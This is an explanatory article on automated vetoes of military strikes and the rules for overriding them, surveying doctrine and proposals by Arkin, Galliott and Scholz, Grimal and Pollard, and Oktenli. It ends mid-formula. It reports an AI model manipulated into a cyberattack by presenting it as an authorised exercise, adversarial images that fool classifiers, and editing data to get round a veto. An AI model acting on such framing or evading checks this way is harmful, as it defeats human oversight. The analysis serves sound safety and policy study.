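# Who may override a machine's veto of a military strike, and under what rules

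## What is a machine veto of a strike, and what does overriding it mean?

A machine veto occurs when an automated check blocks a military strike that a human has ordered or approved. The check might compare the target's coordinates with a register of hospitals, run a blast model over the surrounding buildings, or use an AI model to classify a vehicle in a drone feed as an ambulance. If the result breaks a preset rule, the system blocks the strike. An override is a human decision to let the strike go ahead after the veto.

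Most of the argument about AI in war concerns machines that select and attack targets, and whether anyone can stop them. With a veto, the machine instead blocks a strike, and the difficult question is when a person may override it. Few people have written directly about that question, but armed forces already have detailed rules on who approves a strike, and any veto would have to fit into them.

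### From nomination to weapon release

Armed forces plan many strikes days in advance. Others come up at short notice, against targets that will soon move or hide. US doctrine divides these strikes into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

First, a forward observer, a drone crew, an analyst reading intercepted signals or, increasingly, software nominates the target. Staff in a strike cell, the small headquarters team that runs strikes as they come up, then check whether the nominator identified the target correctly and whether it counts as a military objective, since the law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on anything else. They also check the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, religious buildings and other places that law or policy protects.

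The strike must also satisfy the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force. These are often stricter than the law. A rule might require two independent sources to identify a target, or forbid air strikes on inhabited buildings except to protect troops.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. In the US method, an analyst works through up to five levels. The first is a rough check of whether anything civilian lies within the distance at which the weapon could do damage. If nothing does, the analyst can stop there. Otherwise, the later levels consider a smaller warhead, a different fuze, another direction of attack or the construction of the neighbouring buildings. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates deaths, using tables of how many people usually occupy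 each kind of building by day and by night. The method leaves out people nobody knows about, such as passers-by. It also does not account for a building's occupants having left yesterday unless somebody enters that information.

A legal adviser comments on all this but does not decide. According to the CNN journalist Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, US commanders draw on judge advocates, military lawyers who work inside commands. UK targeting doctrine also includes a policy adviser, according to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks. The legal adviser considers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. In the article's example, an enemy commander in a compound near a cultural site is a lawful target, and the expected damage falls within the limits. But he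 is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, which his death would almost certainly end. An automated check can include some version of the legal question, but it is hard to see what rule would cover the policy question, so a strike that passes every machine check may still be a bad idea.

The target engagement authority, the commander empowered to approve the strike, makes the decision. Who this is depends partly on the estimate of civilian deaths. If the estimate is above a set number, called the civilian casualty threshold, approval passes to a higher echelon, or level of command. Once the authority approves, the cell sends the order to a gun battery, an aircraft or a drone crew. They make a last check before releasing the weapon, and a pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the target can still break off.

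A machine veto could be built into the planning software, the fire-control computer or the weapon itself. A later veto uses more recent information but leaves people less time to challenge it.

### A launcher and a clinic

Suppose a brigade strike cell is watching an enemy missile launcher whose crew is getting ready to leave. The cell has twelve minutes to hit it. The officer in charge approves the strike, but the automated check blocks it because a clinic lies within the predicted blast area. The officer believes the clinic's staff and patients have already left.

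In this invented case, everyone agrees that the launcher is a lawful target, and nobody is aiming at the clinic. The legal test is proportionality, meaning whether the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying an empty clinic would still be civilian harm, but far less than killing patients, so the answer depends mostly on whether anyone is inside. The officer's belief about that and the check's database entry could each be out of date. The officer's belief might rest on drone footage from ten minutes ago or on something a liaison officer heard yesterday.

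The officer could change the plan, abandon the strike or override the veto. To change the plan, the cell could pick a smaller warhead, shift the aim point or wait for the launcher to drive clear of the clinic, then run the check again. If the new plan passes, nobody has overridden anything and the veto has served its purpose. Abandoning the strike also carries a risk, because the launcher's next missile may hit someone.

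Somebody in the cell can also remove the block by changing the clinic's entry from "occupied" to "empty" and having the check run again. No override is recorded, but this is one in substance, because a human decision let the same strike go ahead after a machine veto. The new entry may well be correct, and a force should want its people to correct bad data. But a force that counted only presses of a button marked "override" would miss every case of this kind, including the ones where the new entry was wrong.

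### Vetoes, warnings and recommendations

A hard veto is one that nobody can set aside during the operation, though somebody may rewrite the rule behind it afterwards. A soft veto is one that an authorised person, called the override holder, can set aside by a defined procedure.

| Term | What happens | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Software proposes or ranks options, and a person chooses | The launcher comes third on the cell's list of targets |
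| Warning | Software raises a concern, and the strike proceeds unless a person stops it | A message about the clinic appears, and the missile still leaves on time |
| Soft veto | Software blocks the strike until the override holder lifts the block | Nothing leaves unless the override holder acts within twelve minutes |
| Hard veto | Software blocks the strike, and nobody can lift the block during the operation | The cell changes the strike or loses the launcher |
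| Override | A person lets the strike go ahead after the veto | The missile leaves despite the clinic |
| Stop command | A person halts a strike that the machine would allow | The check finds no problem, but a drone operator sees a queue at the clinic door and calls off the strike |

A machine's alert is a veto if it stops the strike when no one in the cell acts, and a warning if the strike still goes ahead, whatever the label on the screen. A soft veto that any operator can clear with one click, without giving a reason, is for practical purposes a warning.

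Making recommendations is an older and more common job for military software than vetoing strikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s and describes how they generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for commanders. It also gives an example close to a warning. MetaConstellation, a data platform sold by the US company Palantir, automatically notifies users when conditions they have defined are met, according to Palantir. The software doesn't block any action in either role.

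A ranking can still come close to a veto. If the launcher is four-hundredth on a list and the cell works through only the first fifty, nobody will strike it, and nobody will know that the software in effect ruled it out. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which an AI workflow determines which options a commander sees. With a veto, the officer at least knows that something blocked the strike and can ask why.

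Many writers use "override" both for overruling a machine's veto and for stopping a machine's attack. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a well-known Human Rights Watch definition of weapons with a human "on" the loop, in which a human operator oversees the weapons and can "override the robots' actions". That operator stops an attack, whereas an override in the launcher case starts one. A mistaken stop command lets a launcher escape, while a mistaken override may kill the people in the clinic. An argument for letting anyone in the cell halt a strike therefore does not support letting anyone in the cell force one through.

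### Checks that already exist

The US Army's artillery software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, already checks strikes automatically. It compares requests for fire with the boundaries and restricted areas that units have entered into the system, and alerts operators to conflicts. One kind of restricted area is the no-fire area, into which nobody may ordinarily fire. A commander might draw one around a hospital or a refugee camp.

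US doctrine allows two exceptions to that restriction. The headquarters that set up the area may approve fire into it, one mission at a time. If an enemy force attacks from inside the area, the commander of the troops under attack may also fire back to defend them. This is the nearest thing in established practice to an override rule for an automated check, with an override holder (the headquarters that set up the area) and an emergency exception (self-defence). The software only flags the conflict, and people resolve it through the chain of command.

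It is less obvious how far this applies to an AI check. If the block in the launcher case came from a no-fire area that the division drew around the clinic, the brigade knows whom to call. But if it came from a model that put the chance of people in the building at 70 per cent, against a limit of 20, the people who approved the model and chose the limit made no decision about this particular clinic. They did their work perhaps years earlier and on another continent, and the brigade is unlikely to reach them in the next twelve minutes.

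### What AI did in the Iran war

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the most prominent recent case of AI in targeting, and public accounts describe the AI as proposing targets. According to Lyngaas, AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted satellite and signals data and flagged potential targets for commanders. War on the Rocks likewise describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Claude, as helping to generate and prioritise targets. Commentators put the campaign's pace at about a thousand strikes in a day. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has shown how Maven moves a detection into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

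The worst known error of the war was a US strike in February that hit an Iranian elementary school, killing at least 168 children according to Iranian state media. As of May the Pentagon was investigating, and it was not clear whether AI had played any part. A machine veto should have blocked the strike if its data listed the building as a school. But Lyngaas suggests that somebody probably gave the approving commander bad information. A veto that relies on the same database used to nominate the target will repeat any mistake in it. To be worth much, a veto needs a source of information that the people nominating targets did not use.

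No armed force appears to have publicly acknowledged fielding an AI that can block a strike its commander has approved. Researchers have built prototypes of such systems for armed robots. War on the Rocks proposes that militaries adopt an AI "red team" to test each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, but this would challenge recommendations without necessarily blocking strikes. In this field, though, the lack of public acknowledgment is weak evidence that no such system has been fielded. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it has applied its own policy on autonomous weapons.

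### The American rule on human judgment

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued in 2012. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let both commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

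It does not name anyone who may override a machine's veto. It does require senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding, but those approvals cover a type of weapon, not an individual strike. Three other provisions come closer.

The first concerns scope, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a check inside planning software is arguably excluded. DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap around AI in target development generally. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that an AI-driven kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to hitting it) should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a veto built into the chain would presumably come under the directive's testing requirements too.

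Another provision looks much like a veto. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must either end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The first outcome matches a hard veto and the second a soft one, in which the operator releases the block. But the provision guards against a weapon that departs from its commander's intentions. In the launcher case the weapon is doing exactly what the officer intends, and the check protects the clinic from the officer's mistake.

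The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". This reads more naturally as a rule about designing controls that people understand than as permission to switch off a veto, and it does not settle who has the authority to use those controls.

It is debatable whether a hard veto would even comply with the directive. One could argue that it denies the commander on the spot any judgment over the use of force, or that the commander who ordered its installation exercised that judgment in advance. DiNapoli's proposed standard of meaningful human control fits the second reading better, because people can establish that control by various means and at different stages of an AI system's development and use. The drafters were worried about weapons that fire without enough human involvement, and the text does not seem to address weapons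 that block a human's order to fire.

The rule is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what safeguards would apply if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from late July, still treated the update as pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. One may exist, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

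The memorandum does contain hints. The update is to ensure that the AI systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A soft veto would be consistent with that if the person who can override it is in the chain of command, as would a hard veto that a senior commander imposes on subordinates. A hard veto that a manufacturer builds in would be much less consistent with it. Another clause directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, prevent the use of, disable or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on. Strictly, that clause covers vendors interfering with a system, not a system blocking its commanders. But the Pentagon is already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's insistence on limits to how the military uses its technology, and officials would be likely to see a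 veto that only the vendor could remove the same way.

America's allies do not appear to have filled the gap either. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares what the United States, Britain, NATO and Israel have published on AI targeting. It ends with five draft procedures for individual units, because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

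## What override procedures have been proposed?

The detailed proposals for overriding a machine veto come from researchers, and the fullest dates from 2009. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, used funding from the US Army Research Office to design software that would stop armed robots from breaking the laws of war. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe what people would have to do to make such a robot fire anyway, but suggest that it might be better not to build the override.

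### Arkin's governor and advisor

In Arkin's design, a piece of software called the ethical governor can veto a strike. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it checks each lethal action before the weapon fires. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, shows operators what they are taking responsibility for and handles any override.

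The governor works from two lists of rules. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and include a ban on attacking hospitals. The obligations come from the rules for a particular mission, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys inside a marked zone. The robot may fire only if the shot breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. If F₁, F₂ and so on mean "the shot breaks this prohibition", and O₁, O₂ and so on mean "this obligation applies", the rule is:

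permission = not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

So it isn't enough for a shot to be lawful, and a robot with no obligations on its list never fires.

If a shot passes, the governor searches for the least harmful way to take it. It estimates the damage from each available weapon and release point and compares the result with a limit that rises with the importance of the target. In one simulation, a drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings, though anyone in the taxi might have died. The weapon data and harm limits were invented for the demonstration. For the strike beside the clinic, a governor like this would try other warheads and aim points by itself, and the officer would face a veto only if none of them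 worked.

The governor checks shots that a robot proposes, whereas a human orders the strike on the launcher. Arkin and colleagues largely cover human orders too. They hold that an armed robot should refuse an unethical order, and they want the system to keep warning operators who control a weapon directly.

In a survey from the same project, reported in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. US respondents were less willing than others to grant that right. The typical respondent was a young, well-educated Western man who liked technology, so the figure is weak evidence of what soldiers or the public at large think. The published summary doesn't cover whether a human should be able to overrule the refusal.

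### The permission-to-fire table

The governor outputs a true-or-false value, which Arkin and colleagues call permission-to-fire. The operator sets a second one, the override, which makes four possible cases.

| Case | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False (do not fire) | False | False | The weapon stays silent |
| 2 | False (do not fire) | True | True | The weapon can fire despite the veto |
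| 3 | True (may fire) | False | True | The robot fires, as its orders require |
| 4 | True (may fire) | True | False | The operator stops the robot from firing |

The table follows the exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Setting the override to true therefore reverses the governor's decision. Arkin and colleagues use "override" for both reversals, but only in case 2 does a human make a weapon fire after a veto, since case 4 is a stop command.

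The proposal sets very different procedures for stopping a strike and for firing against the machine's veto. One operator can issue a stop command at once from the console, which the proposal compares to an emergency stop. The interface should show which mission obligations the operator is neglecting, but nobody has to read an explanation first. Firing against the veto requires two people and a good deal of reading, because a mistake there could lead to what the proposal calls atrocities. This difference rests on the assumption that a mistaken stop command usually does less harm than a mistaken override.

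If engineers implement the exclusive OR literally, the weapon can fire even when both the operator and the governor have correctly decided to hold. Suppose the operator sees a queue at the clinic door and sends a stop command just as the governor detects the queue through its own sensors and withdraws permission. The governor's value is now false and the operator's is true, so the final value is true and the weapon can fire. A real system would need separate "hold" and "fire" commands whose meanings don't depend on the governor's setting. The design already needs software that can distinguish the two, since only one of them requires a second person.

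### An override from start to finish

Arkin and colleagues describe the steps of an override in several passages. In the launcher case, the steps would go roughly in this order.

1. The screen shows the officer each prohibition that the strike would break, with the reasoning behind it. Here that would be the rule protecting medical facilities and a blast estimate that reaches the clinic. The officer can ask for more detail, down to the relevant law of war, and can read any expert opinion on similar cases.
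2. The officer acknowledges each violation and ticks it off. Each tick lifts only that one rule, so a strike that breaks three rules needs three ticks.
3. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, each send a coded message. The messages must arrive in the right order, and neither may come from the platform that carries the weapon. The advisor checks that both are valid. Arkin and colleagues adapted this step from a 2007 US safety rule for unmanned systems.
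4. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities, who review it later. It also notifies legal counsel, both inside the US military and at "International Authorities" whom the design does not name.
5. The governor goes on checking the strike even though it can no longer block it. Just before release, a short warning lists the remaining violations and adds, where it applies, that no mission rule requires the shot. Only then can the operator fire.

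Once the override takes effect, Arkin and colleagues treat the robot as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous, and the people who authorised the override take all the responsibility. The notice to lawyers is partly a deterrent, since an operator who knows that counsel will hear at once should think harder, but it may also deter an officer whose override would be justified.

The published procedure gives no times for these steps. An officer with twelve minutes would have to read, tick boxes, find a superior and wait for two messages to clear.

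A larger problem is that the override was designed for people who knowingly break the laws of war. Arkin and colleagues start from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows that a leader might break those laws in the face of "imminent catastrophe" and must then carry the guilt. Their robot always follows the law, and only humans may decide to break it. The officer in the launcher case, however, thinks the strike is lawful and the machine has its facts wrong. Under the procedure, he must acknowledge a violation he doesn't believe he is committing, and no step requires him to explain why he thinks the clinic is empty. For a dispute about facts, the most useful addition would be a line where the officer names the fact the machine has wrong and the source of the correction, so that the second person has something to check.

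The design also leaves open a less visible way around the veto, which is to edit the data. Changing the permanent rules that encode the laws of war takes two keys, but the intelligence those rules draw on, such as the clinic's database entry, doesn't appear to have similar protection.

Arkin and colleagues say that overriding the prohibitions is "generally not recommended" and that it "may be wise to omit" the option "entirely", so that operators never get the chance to violate the laws of war and the system can err only towards not firing. This argument is strong if people use overrides mainly to act unlawfully, but weaker if they use them mainly to correct the machine's mistakes. Whether a veto should be absolute therefore depends a good deal on which use is more common.

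### What the 2009 test covered

Arkin's team built only the part of the responsibility advisor that operators use before a mission. It checks the operator's authorisation and training date, then lists missions that a commander has already approved. The operator accepts each obligation in turn, then any prohibitions that have changed since training, and finally types a name to accept responsibility.

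In the feasibility test, an experimenter played a user new to the system and ran two missions based on real events. The first was based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The advisor correctly told the user that the mission required firing on such targets but that the rules forbade it near cultural property. The second was based on footage of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three men laying a bomb and were then told to kill the one they had wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners and the laws of war.

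The test therefore showed that the software could retrieve the right rules and display them, but it did not measure whether real operators would read them, understand them or decide differently because of them. Nobody overrode a veto in the test, so there is no evidence on how long the two messages take or whether a superior would ever decline to send the second. Arkin and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and said that further experiments would compare advised users with unadvised ones. In his final report to the Army, Arkin lists a video of an operator interface for the governor, but no trial in which operators used the override.

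The simulations of the governor assume that the robot can accurately tell fighters from civilians and correctly estimate its own certainty, which is the hardest part of the problem.

It isn't clear whether the design ever left the laboratory. According to a news story in Communications of the ACM, nobody knew when the Defense Department intended to use the system, if ever. Arkin has since returned to the subject with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, reuses the example of the convoy beside the hospital, this time to score how ready a weapon is for lawful use. A score of 0 marks an illegal use and 1 the legal minimum. The scoring would help a force decide whether to field a weapon, but the paper contains no procedure for overriding one.

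### A weapon that aborts when something unexpected appears

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much narrower veto. The machine would recognise a short list of things it must never hit, covering protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If one appeared unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon would abort despite its order. Galliott and Scholz regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at a machine that reasons about everything the law permits, but they think such broad reasoning is prone to error, particularly on proportionality.

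This is a machine veto in the full sense, because people choose the target and the weapon blocks the strike. Galliott and Scholz describe no way to override it, and in a missile's last seconds there would rarely be time to do so.

The word "unexpectedly," however, means that the weapon reacts only to protected objects the planners did not anticipate, and the targeting process, outside the weapon, determines what counts as anticipated. The weapon would abort if its camera detected a red cross on the roof of a clinic the planners had never heard of. In the launcher case, the strike cell already knows about the clinic, so the weapon would presumably fly on, even if the decision to strike was a bad one.

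Under the proposal, planners could also get around the veto before launch by telling the weapon to expect a red cross. Galliott and Scholz don't present this as an override, but it has the same effect, and they don't specify who may do it. The weapon would log its response for later review, but a reviewer would also need the planners' records to catch a false "expected" entry.

An enemy could exploit a veto this predictable by painting a red cross on a launcher. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already a war crime and that planners could ask the Red Cross which sites are genuine, so false ones would stand out. They also consider whether an enemy could doctor an image so that software misreads it. One team had altered stop signs so that an image classifier took them for speed-limit signs every time. Another team then showed that a detector, which has to find the sign in a scene before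 identifying it, still recognised them. Galliott and Scholz concede that outdoor conditions need more research. Both experiments are about eight years old and used road signs, so they are weak evidence about weapons.

### Software that refuses orders

The lawyers Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), propose a far wider role for the machine. They want an AI to examine military orders "as though it was a military lawyer" and to refuse those that fail.

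The proposed test begins by authenticating the order. The software then checks whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It repeats these checks while the order is being carried out. It then compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement, and checks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. If the order fails at any stage, the software can respond in three ways.

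- Passive refusal tells the order-giver about the problem and allows a similar order.
- Active refusal rejects the order immediately but allows similar ones later.
- Preventative refusal rejects the order and blocks similar ones from then on.

Passive refusal is close to a soft veto that the order-giver can override alone. In the launcher case, the officer would see the objection and could repeat the order. If the software then let it through, the refusal would be little more than a warning. With active refusal, the software would presumably run the same test on the repeated order and reject it again unless something had changed. Preventative refusal is closest to a hard veto, and Grimal and Pollard do not name anyone who may lift it.

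In one of their examples, a pilot fires during a dogfight, but the software has information that falling debris could hit civilians or friendly troops whom the pilot has not taken into account. They think passive or active refusal would fit, and that the software might have to skip the wider review because there is no time. In another, a robot is ordered to get information "by any means necessary". It must refuse to torture anyone even if its own country's manuals allow it, because doctrine can add detail to treaty obligations but cannot weaken them.

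The last example is a nuclear launch order that reaches a submarine just before communications fail. Grimal and Pollard choose passive refusal here, although preventative refusal seems the obvious choice for the most destructive weapon there is. They argue that strategic decisions will stay with humans and that the software should caution the commander. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that the software should intercept the order and prevent the launch if another weapon would achieve a similar result. They may well be right that states would never accept more than a warning, but this makes their veto weakest where a mistaken order would kill the most people.

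They also argue that the software is most useful high up the chain of command, because an order is hard to recall once it has gone out to several launch sites. They suggest that it could replace one of the two people who verify each stage of an American nuclear launch, so two people would no longer have to agree at each stage.

All of this depends on software that can weigh civilian lives against military advantage and recognise when an order is motivated by revenge. Grimal and Pollard assume that future systems will be capable enough to seem, at first sight, conscious. They have no prototype, and their test does not specify what the software should record.

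### A check outside the AI

The most recent proposal addresses the opposite worry, that a machine will act without permission. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, set it out in June 2026 for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. His main example is a cyberattack disclosed in 2025, in which intruders got an AI model to take part by presenting the attack as an authorised exercise. He argues that safeguards built into a model share its blind spots, so the binding check should be a separate mechanism at the point of action, preferably tied to hardware that the AI does not control.

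Under his scheme, a system could reposition itself or collect sensor data on its own. A human would have to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm, such as an attack by a loitering munition near protected civilian infrastructure. If no authorisation came within a set time, the system would abort.

Under Oktenli's scheme, the launcher's munition would hold its attack until the officer approved, and abandon it if the officer did not respond. But the officer did approve, and the scheme does not block a human who has the authority and uses it badly. It is therefore a safeguard against machines more than a machine veto of people. It is still useful for designing such a veto, because if clever wording can defeat a check inside the AI, moving the check outside is an obvious improvement.

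He also points out that checking actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over a sequence. A machine's veto would miss it too if each of twenty strikes on one neighbourhood were checked separately and found to be within the limit.

In August he wrote another article for the Modern War Institute, on how a weapon that has lost permission to fire should regain it. He argues that bad data should remove permission immediately, but one good reading should not restore it. The weapon should need evidence that holds up over time, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or some combination. Permission should also lapse if the evidence behind it changes before the weapon fires. That last rule would make Arkin's override safer. If two people release a strike because they believe the clinic is empty, and a new image shows an ambulance at the door, their approval should expire.

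One objection is that an enemy who knows that bad data restricts firing will jam everything to create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that full permission on bad data merely "converts uncertainty into permission". A weapon that may not fire can still navigate, track the target and relay its sensor data. This is a fair answer for a munition that can wait, but it helps less when the launcher is about to leave.

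*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that would apply rules of engagement and commander's intent, written as executable clauses, before a military system acts. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone whose authority lapses at preset limits if it loses contact. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later one.

The table compares the four main proposals. Only Arkin's says in any detail how a human would force a strike through.

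| Proposal | What the check blocks | Can anyone override it? | Who? | What does the system log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin and colleagues | A lethal action that breaks a rule, or that no mission rule requires | Yes, though they suggest leaving the option out | Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior | The override, with immediate notice to higher authorities and legal counsel |
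| Galliott and Scholz | An ordered strike, if a protected symbol, protected site or surrender appears unexpectedly | No procedure after launch, but planners can mark the object as expected beforehand | Whoever controls the targeting data | The weapon's response |
| Grimal and Pollard | An order that fails authentication, the law of war, or the rules of engagement | Depends on the refusal: passive refusal lets the order-giver try again | The order-giver for passive refusal, nobody named for preventative refusal | Not specified |
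| Oktenli | A high-stakes action by an autonomous system that no human has authorised | Not applicable, since human authorisation is what releases the action | An operator or commander, at an unspecified echelon | A record that an after-action review can read, with no list of contents |

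## Should a veto be absolute or open to override?

Arkin and colleagues designed an override and then suggested leaving it out. Galliott and Scholz gave their weapon no override. An officer watching a launcher crew pack up beside a clinic he believes is empty would badly want one. Whether he should have it depends largely on how often the machine's veto is wrong when people lift it. Nobody appears to have published that figure for military strikes. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where software has been blocking doctors' orders for about two decades, with a little more from cockpits and laboratories.

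### The case for a hard veto

The only mistake a hard veto can cause is stopping a strike that should have gone ahead. The law of war is lenient about that mistake because it permits armed forces to attack military objectives but never obliges them to. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses this feature of the law to argue against autonomous weapons. It says that even if a weapon obeyed the law better than any soldier, it would use force to the full extent the law allows, and nobody would be left to decide against a legal shot. Under a hard veto, the officer keeps the freedom to hold fire and loses only the power to fire when the check forbids it.

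The argument that a veto errs only towards not firing leaves out how serious those errors can be. Blocking a strike may lead to serious harm even when the law doesn't require the strike. If a missile launcher gets away, its next missile may land on an apartment block, where civilians are also at risk.

The argument from pressure seems stronger. A colonel, or a platoon on the radio that wants the launcher destroyed, can press a captain to lift a soft veto, but pressure is useless if the captain has no power to lift it. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that soldiers face heavy social pressure, sometimes to break the law, and that criminal law still holds them responsible. A formal power to choose is enough for their argument, but it is less clear that it is enough to protect patients in a clinic when a furious superior is pressing the captain to lift the veto.

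But the colonel can instead press an analyst to edit the clinic's database entry, so the argument holds only if the force protects the data as carefully as the rule.

One answer to the complaint that a hard veto takes humans out of the decision is that they can control a machine indirectly. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, which includes an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from justified trust in the machine's performance that its makers earn through design and testing. A hard veto relies on indirect control. The paper quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's strikes exercises little judgment, and that people can also exercise judgment through automation. An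 operator who reflexively overrides vetoes exercises little judgment too. However, judgment built into a machine in advance covers only the situations that somebody foresaw.

### The case for a soft veto

Automated checks make mistakes. A database may be two years old, a model may mistake a bakery van for an ambulance, or an occupancy table may count patients who have already fled a clinic. Under an absolute veto, each of these errors blocks a lawful strike, even when everyone in the strike cell can see the error. This is the simplest argument for allowing an override, and probably the best one.

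An enemy can also exploit a veto that nobody can lift. Besides the red cross painted on a launcher, Galliott and Scholz raise a worse possibility, a pattern that a weapon's seeker identifies as a red cross but the human eye can't see. An officer watching the drone feed would see an ordinary launcher but couldn't override the veto. The reverse deception would hide a genuine emblem from the software but not from people, who would then need a command to stop the strike.

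Their remedy is to publish the detection software and its training images, so that engineers everywhere can attack and improve them. That has worked for some kinds of security software, though it also lets an enemy practise defeating the system. They add that a site whose people attack an incoming weapon in self-defence isn't behaving like a humanitarian one, so it doesn't need the veto. This is less convincing, because an air-defence crew parked beside a hospital can shoot at a missile while the doctors inside take no part.

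An absolute veto could also endanger troops under attack. US doctrine makes a self-defence exception for no-fire areas, so a veto without one would be stricter than the rule it was supposed to enforce, and a platoon could die as a result. The platoon could still use its rifles, which no software governs, and might be able to withdraw, but sometimes neither would be enough for it to survive.

The last argument is that it seems unfair to hold commanders responsible for a mission's outcome when a machine's veto prevents them from achieving it. This argument is weaker than it appears, because commanders already work under rules of engagement they didn't write. A battalion commander who obeys a ban on bombing a bridge isn't held responsible for leaving it standing. Likewise, responsibility for the lost launcher would pass up to whoever imposed the hard veto. That works only if an identifiable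 officer imposed it, and not if the limit came from a contractor's default settings.

### Tool, coach or enforcer

Many designs lie between a machine that advises and one that nobody can overrule. War on the Rocks' *Military AI*, published in May 2025, provides terms for describing them. It begins with My Lai, the Vietnamese village where US soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in March 1968. Hugh Thompson, a US helicopter pilot, saw what was happening, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged the orders of the lieutenant in charge, William Calley. The article discusses whether a drone could one day do what Thompson did.

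The article's answer depends on the AI's discretion and on human agency. Discretion is how far the AI may weigh goals against each other. An alarm clock that rings at seven is a tool, while one that recommends a job with later hours is more like a coach. Human agency is whether people can disregard the AI. A drone that sends soldiers pictures of the civilians in front of them is a coach if they can ignore it. A drone that threatens to shoot them unless they stop is an enforcer. The article treats agency as a spectrum, and a drone that reports to headquarters when a commander ignores it falls somewhere in the middle.

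In these terms, a hard veto is a mild enforcer, since it withholds fire but threatens nobody. A soft veto falls between coach and enforcer, depending on the override procedure. It's barely a coach if one click lifts it, but close to an enforcer if lifting it takes two people and sends an automatic message to the lawyers. So the choice between hard and soft is partly a matter of degree.

The three labels combine how much discretion the machine has with whether a human can override it, though a designer can vary these separately. Absolute vetoes are easiest to defend when the machine has the least discretion. A rule against firing on any hospital on a list, for example, involves almost none, even if nobody can override it. The more alarming combination is wide discretion with no override, such as software that weighs civilian lives against military advantage and then permanently blocks an order.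 Grimal and Pollard's AI lawyer comes near this when it uses preventative refusal.

My Lai is an imperfect guide because Calley's men were on foot, and a check in a strike cell's computer would not have stopped them. It also differs from the launcher case, which is a dispute about facts, because a person with an override at My Lai would have used it to commit a crime.

### When allowing overrides pays

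Some arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Compare a hard veto with a soft one over many vetoes, and let:

- c be the share of vetoes that are correct, meaning that the strike really was forbidden
- A be the harm done by a forbidden strike
- B be the loss from blocking a lawful one
- w be the share of correct vetoes that people override (wrongly)
- r be the share of mistaken vetoes that people override (rightly)

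For each veto, a soft design recovers on average (1 − c)·r lawful strikes that a hard design would have lost, and each is worth B. It also lets through c·w forbidden strikes, and each costs A. Allowing overrides therefore pays when:

(1 − c)·r·B > c·w·A

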